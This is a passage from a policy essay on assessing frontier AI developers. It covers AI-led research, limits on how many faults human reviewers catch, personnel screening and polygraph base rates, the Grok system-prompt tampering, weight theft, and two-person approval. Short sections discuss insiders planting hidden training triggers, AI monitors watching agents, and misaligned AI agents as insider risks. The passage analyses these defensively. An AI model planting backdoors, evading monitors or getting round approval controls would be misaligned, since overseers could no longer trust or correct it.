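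This is better evidence than the FDA's pilot could provide, because Bennear compared plants by what they released rather than by the quality of their paperwork. It still depends on what the plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of the same kind of planning, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant under scrutiny might appear dirtier because it reports more carefully, or cleaner because nobody can check its figures and it reports less than it released.

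The pollution study supports requiring AI developers to study their own hazards more than it supports grading the developers. Planning rules can improve the average plant even if an inspector who reads two plans cannot tell which plant will have the next spill. To show that inspectors can identify the more dangerous companies, researchers would need to compare inspectors' ratings with later accidents. This would be difficult in AI, which has only a few frontier developers and no equivalent of pounds of toxic chemicals to add up.

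### When AI does part of the building

Regulators usually judge a company's competence partly by its staff's qualifications and whether someone independent checks their work. AI now does some of that work. Anthropic says its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic calculated the 26% figure internally, using its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised what Claude led.

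In an outside study of Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR researchers examined data on training and computing power, looked at results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but said this share was very uncertain.

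METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and that progress did not yet depend on work that AI did entirely by itself. This seems to conflict with a casual reading of "leads", but both descriptions could be accurate, because a model may organise a piece of work while a person still chooses the question and judges the answer. The percentage does not show what Claude led, so a regulator who wants to know how much of a company's work its staff still understand would need to see examples.

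The estimate of speed also has weaknesses. Diario Popular notes that METR's measure covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and may therefore exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster.

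If AI does a growing share of the development work, an assessor cannot judge a developer's competence from its staff alone. The assessor also has to test the company's internal models to learn how reliable they are. Part of developer-based assessment then becomes design-based assessment of a different model, which may never go on sale and may be the hardest for outsiders to access, as OpenAI's research model was.

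A competent AI developer would be an "intelligent customer" of its own models, as a British nuclear company must be of its contractors. It would employ people who can judge the models' work, notice when it is wrong and stop it. These people may need AI to keep up with the models. OpenAI already uses AI to watch its agents' reasoning, and hopes that severe problems will eventually trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. The company then needs evidence that the monitoring model does not share the blind spots of the models it watches.

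Doubling the speed of development could put a heavy strain on human reviewers. Suppose models make 1,000 changes a week to a company's software and one in 100 has a serious fault. Reviewers who catch 90% of the faults let one through each week. If the models then make 2,000 changes a week and the same reviewers, now more hurried, catch only 70%, six faults get through. A company could measure its catch rate by planting known faults and counting how many its reviewers find. An assessor could ask each year for the catch rate and the number of changes that nobody reviewed.

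## Where screening of individuals still matters

Some jobs at an AI developer give one person enough power to get around the company's procedures. Older industries with such jobs assess the person as well as the organisation. A competence licence shows that someone can do the work, while reliability screening looks for signs that they might misuse dangerous access or be unfit to have it. Someone can pass one check and fail the other, as a skilled reactor operator who is open to blackmail would.

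| American programme | What it checks | How often | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional engineer's licence | Degree, supervised experience, two exams | Renewal every one to three years, usually with further training | No licence; a state board can also suspend or revoke one |
| Reactor operator's licence | Written exam, operating test, health | Licence lasts six years; operating test every year, written exam and medical every two | No work at the controls until the operator retrains and passes |
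| Personnel Reliability Program for nuclear weapons | Background investigation, medical and personnel records, interview | Before assignment, then continuous observation | Suspension or removal from nuclear duties |
| Unescorted access to a nuclear power plant | Identity, work and credit history, criminal record, psychological assessment, drugs and alcohol | Random drug tests, yearly review by a supervisor, new record checks at least every five years | Loss of access, for at least 14 days after a first positive drug test and five years after a second |
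| Security risk assessment for dangerous pathogens | Criminal, immigration and terrorism databases | Every five years in 2009, now every three | No access, with a right of appeal |

### Licences for competence

An engineer's licence matters most for structures such as bridges, where a licensed engineer has to seal the drawings and is personally answerable for them. Most engineers who work for manufacturers don't need a licence. Software engineers mostly ignored the licensing exam designed for them. The council that sets the American exams introduced it in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it.

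A general licence for AI researchers would be even harder to design. Examiners need questions with agreed answers, but nobody has established what makes a frontier model safe, so a candidate could master the current methods and still build something dangerous.

The reactor operator's licence is a better model because it is narrow. It covers one named plant, and candidates take part of the operating test in a simulator of the control room. Some jobs at an AI developer are specific enough to assess this way, such as deciding whether to stop a test after a warning. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at a warning about the company's agents and let the test continue. A developer could put candidates for such work through simulated incidents, including false alarms, and give the job only to those who stop the right tests. An outside assessor could watch the simulations.

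### Checks on reliability

Reliability programmes began with nuclear and chemical weapons. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) lists what they may include: interviews with character references, a full medical history, psychological tests, polygraph examinations and credit checks. Supervisors and colleagues also have to report worrying changes in behaviour. Much of this requires judgement, so two officials could read the same file differently.

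The check for people who work with *select agents*, the germs and toxins that the US government considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops, requires much less judgement. Anyone who wants to work with them unescorted gives fingerprints and answers questions about their past, and the FBI searches federal databases. The law lists the grounds for refusal, which include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism.

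Fewer than 1% of applicants fell into a forbidden category, according to figures the board received in 2009. The board took this as a sign that laboratories already screen out unsuitable people, or that the prospect of a check deters them from applying. Both explanations are plausible, but the rate would also be low if the check missed most dangerous people, and a database search can find only people who already have a record.

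### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Screening for rare offenders has a statistical problem that better interviewers can't remove. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates it with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of whom are spies. Everyone takes a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. The examiner can set the test either to catch most spies or to clear most loyal employees.

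| Setting | People who fail | Spies among them | People who pass | Spies among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1,606 | 8 | 8,394 | 2 |
| Strict | 41 | 2 | 9,959 | 8 |

With the sensitive setting, only one in 201 of the people who fail is a spy. The 1,598 others who fail are loyal employees whose careers may be in danger. The strict setting raises the proportion of spies to about one in 20 but misses eight of the ten spies.

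The general formula shows where the trouble comes from. Let b be the share of spies in the workforce (the *base rate*), s the chance that a spy fails the test, and f the chance that a loyal employee fails it. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is then

sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

In the sensitive setting, b is 0.001, s is 0.8 and f is about 0.16. Loyal employees outnumber spies by 999 to one, so even a modest f produces far more false alarms than true ones. For someone who fails the test to be as likely a spy as a loyal employee, f would have to fall to about 0.0008, which is 1/200 of its value in the example.

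The real odds are probably worse, because the example assumes a more accurate test than the National Research Council thought a polygraph could be. Its committee drew on 57 studies, all about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Screening questions are vaguer than a question about a specific incident, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" Honest employees may be unsure how to answer when asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. A trained spy may also be able to control the reactions that the machine measures. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying.

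Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who test positive, and no such test exists for spies. The committee therefore advised that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failure should only start an investigation, and no one should lose their job over a failure alone. It accepted that the test might deter some offenders and prompt others to confess, but warned that agencies with too much faith in the polygraph might relax their other precautions. In 2006 the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, stopped giving screening tests unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

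The same formula applies to any check on people, including a psychological interview or software that looks for unusual behaviour at work. Before an AI developer buys such a product, it should ask the vendor for the false-positive rate, f, as well as the detection rate, s, because a 90% detection rate doesn't show how many honest staff the product will accuse.

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI came to focus on Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at an Army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010. But no court tested the evidence, and a scientific review found that the genetic findings by themselves could not prove where the spores came from.

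If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker already had legitimate access and expertise, so locks and guards would not have kept him out. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists who studied Ivins's records reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it. This finding is the best argument for more intrusive screening. But the panel already knew whose records to read and what he was supposed to have done. A screener in 1980 would have seen many people with troubled histories, almost all of whom were harmless.

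The killings led the US government to ask its biosecurity board whether everyone with access to select agents should go through a national reliability programme. In May 2009 the board advised against one. It had found little evidence that psychological tests, credit checks and similar measures could identify a dangerous insider. Psychological tests could detect major mental illness but were very unlikely to detect malicious intent. Credit checks were "essentially meaningless" for a workforce that ranged from indebted students to tenured professors. The board also feared that the burden would drive good scientists into other fields or the research abroad.

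The board recommended better database checks and a stronger culture of responsibility. It said engaged managers, who know their staff well enough to notice a change, were often cited as the best defence. That advice is sensible, but it rested on the opinions of people the board consulted, so the evidence for it was no stronger than that for the measures the board rejected. The board also had no briefing on what the anthrax investigation had found about personnel reliability, although that case had prompted the question.

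The government later went somewhat further than the board had advised. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have had to assess people's suitability before giving them access and monitor them afterwards. Monitoring addresses a weakness of screening. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) points out that people accused or convicted in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had already passed their screening.

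### People who can change a model or its instructions

Tests of the model would reveal mistakes or misconduct by many of an AI developer's employees. Screening is most useful for the few who could do serious harm that those tests would miss or find too late, including people who can change what a model learns or the instructions it receives.

On 14 May 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to the company's statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, someone had changed Grok's *system prompt* at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer's software gives the model along with each user's message. The new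 text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

The change to Grok's instructions didn't require retraining the model, so an inspector who had tested Grok on 13 May and compared the fingerprint of its weights on 14 May would have found a perfect match. Users noticed the change within hours because the answers were bizarre. A subtler instruction, such as one to recommend a certain company's products, might have lasted much longer.

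xAI already required a review of changes to the prompt, but said that this process "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of its system prompts. It had given a similar explanation for an incident that February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee, The Decoder reports. xAI did not name the person responsible for the May change, and the account is its own, so nobody outside can tell whether a background check would have found anything. The review process failed either way. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for odd instructions, but they still have to trust that the published text is the text in use.

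People who can alter training could do more lasting damage. An engineer could plant a secret trigger or a hidden objective, which auditors often miss, by adding examples to the training data or changing what earns a reward. Hibbard's proposal to screen the "teachers" of young AIs would have covered some of these people, though today screening would also include the engineers who maintain the training software.

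### People who can copy weights

Testing a model can't reveal that someone has copied its weights, just as it can't reveal a stolen training method. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why weights are an attractive target. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Anyone who stole its weights could have run it without restrictions or monitoring for less than a cent per thousand words or so, and OpenAI could not have recovered the copy.

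No public case has yet shown an employee convicted of stealing a frontier model's weights. The nearest proven theft concerned the machines that train the models. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founding another. He also had an intern use his badge so that he would appear to be at the office while he was in China, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

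In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

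A background check when Google hired Ding would probably have found nothing relevant, since prosecutors say the thefts began three years later, when another company was trying to recruit him. A control on large uploads to personal accounts might have stopped him within days, whatever his reasons. This case favours monitoring the data over investigating the person, though one case can't show which safeguard works best in general.

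Weights are easier to monitor than documents because they are so large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold it to 100 megabits per second, copying it would take about 44 hours, which gives a security team time to notice. At 10 megabits per second, it would take more than 18 days. RAND adds that most people who work with a model only need to query it or run experiments on it, so the company can give them an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

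Ideas are much harder to protect, because a training method may fit on one page or in an engineer's memory. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's work to such methods and identify 44 ways they could leak. The experts they consulted rated the human routes, including casual conversation, as highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries. The main defence is *compartmentalisation*, giving each person only the part of the secret that their work requires. The report sets out five levels of security. Formal insider-threat programmes appear at the third, and vetting to government standards only at the fourth and fifth, along with isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend a level, but they expect the top two to change how a company works and perhaps to require the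 government's help.

### What developers have to do about insiders

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out measures for developers of the most capable models to protect unreleased weights from insiders, including background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights, and regular reviews of who has access. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law lets developers choose their methods and does not require any particular vetting.

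Companies have added their own controls. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was investing in safeguards against insiders and that it shared unreleased weights only with Microsoft. In May 2025, Anthropic began requiring two people to authorise access to weights and limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. But the security standard it adopted then expressly excluded threats from sophisticated insiders and employees working for a foreign state, the people the most intrusive screening is meant to find.

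The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that frontier companies are broadly at the third of RAND's five security levels for protecting model weights. That is enough to disrupt criminal gangs and ordinary insiders, but not the best-resourced states. The newsletter also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. They could use the model, which is less serious than copying it. A company that vets only its own employees would leave this route open.

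### People who inspect

Inspectors need screening too, because a good inspector, such as a METR researcher inside Anthropic, has access to much of what a thief would want. An inspector could also hide a fault in return for a bribe or a job. A report that wrongly finds no faults may do more harm than no report, because others will rely on it.

A government can screen inspectors even when they work for the company they inspect. Huawei employed the engineers who examined its code for Britain, but they had to hold Developed Vetting, one of the British government's most demanding clearances, so the government could exclude an engineer it distrusted. The clearance did more to protect British secrets than to ensure the quality of the inspections, which depended on the engineers' skill and on the Oversight Board.

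For people who inspect AI systems, financial ties may be a better guide to bias than a criminal record. A regulator can check those ties objectively, with little need to guess at anyone's character. It can also have a second team repeat part of an evaluation without seeing the first team's results, which catches carelessness as well as corruption.

### Two-person approval, access limits and logs

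Structural safeguards restrict what anyone can do, so they don't depend on judging who is trustworthy. Under *two-person approval*, one engineer proposes a change and the software blocks it until another approves. The American military applies the same idea to nuclear weapons by letting nobody be alone with one, regardless of how well they did in the reliability programme.

The details of a review process matter a great deal. Suppose two engineers out of 100 conspire to plant a harmful instruction. If engineers choose their own reviewers, the two can approve each other's changes every time. If software picks the reviewer at random from the other 99, each conspirator has only a 1 in 99 chance of getting the accomplice. Otherwise an honest colleague reviews the change, and if honest reviewers catch 90% of harmful changes, most attempts will fail and leave a record. The software also has to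 enforce the rule, because someone at xAI got around its review process.

A company can limit harm further by reducing the number of people with access, which RAND recommends as an immediate step along with insider-threat programmes. This also makes screening work better. Suppose 500 people can copy a model's weights and one of them plans to. A test as good as the sensitive polygraph in the example would have an 80% chance of catching the thief and wrongly flag about 80 other people. If the company can cut the list to 50, the thief may lose access altogether. Even if the thief stays on the list, the test would flag only about eight innocent people, few enough to investigate each one carefully.

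If somebody reads them, change logs and file-access records help a company find out what happened and undo it. They also deter people who expect to be caught, but they don't block anyone by themselves. They are useful for protecting a system prompt, which engineers can restore in minutes, and much less useful once weights have been stolen.

Structural safeguards also have drawbacks. Researchers work more slowly if they have to wait for approval, and they may start approving each other's changes without reading them. The biosecurity board's public consultation in 2009 found a general lack of support for a two-person rule in pathogen laboratories, according to slides from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Compartments also make it harder for staff to notice problems in each other's work. A researcher who can't see how a model was trained is less likely to realise that something is wrong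 with it.

Structural safeguards can also restrain AI agents. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model working inside a government agency can pose much the same risk as a disloyal employee, and that insider-threat programmes have not adapted. An AI agent has no criminal record or credit history to check, but software can still block it from copying weights or changing a prompt without approval. The approver should not be another copy of the same model.

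These safeguards still depend on trusting some people. An administrator who controls the approval software can switch it off, and whoever manages the logs can delete them. Splitting these powers between teams helps, but a few people will always be able to defeat the safeguards if they work together. Those people are the strongest candidates for thorough screening. Executives are strong candidates too, because employees may find it hard to refuse their orders.

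### Privacy, nationality and dissent

In thorough screening, an employer or official reads people's medical records, examines their debts and asks about their relationships. Most people would probably accept this for a soldier who guards a nuclear weapon, but it is harder to justify for a researcher who studies why a chatbot flatters its users. The biosecurity board also warned that someone who seems vulnerable to coercion because of debt or an affair may never give in to it. People who expect to lose their job for seeing a psychiatrist may avoid treatment, which would make them less reliable.

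Nationality is easy to check but is a poor guide to conduct. Ding is a Chinese national, and his case may tempt American companies to exclude others from his country. Suppose that one in 1,000 researchers from some country would steal secrets, compared with one in 10,000 of everyone else. A company that excluded everyone from that country would turn away 999 honest people for each thief, and it would still trust any thieves who came from elsewhere. These rates are invented, but the company would turn away just as many honest people per thief if the second rate were much lower. The pathogen rules do bar nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. A similar rule would not have excluded Ding, because China is not on that list and he was also a permanent resident from 2021.

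The board wanted checks on foreign scientists to be as rigorous as checks on Americans, but quick enough not to hinder hiring. These aims conflict when the records are in another country, especially if its government won't share them. A full security clearance typically takes months even for an American. An AI company that needs someone next week may hire a less able person with simpler paperwork, and the rejected candidate may go to a rival with weaker security.

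Screening can also silence people a regulator needs to hear from. Reliability programmes depend on colleagues reporting each other, and they let managers remove someone's access on a judgement that is hard to disprove. An employee who complains about a dangerous test may look "unreliable" to the manager whose project depends on it. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company is protecting its secrets or punishing a critic, as in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals. The biosecurity board wanted procedures against frivolous and retaliatory reports, and noted that junior staff may be reluctant to report a senior colleague.

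A right of appeal to somebody outside the company would help, as would requiring managers to give their reasons in writing. Structural safeguards carry less of this risk, because two-person approval treats critics and loyal employees alike. Logs are an exception, because a record of who opened which document can help a company trace an employee who warned a regulator as easily as it can help trace a thief. The people who read the logs should therefore not report to the managers whom a whistleblower is likely to accuse.
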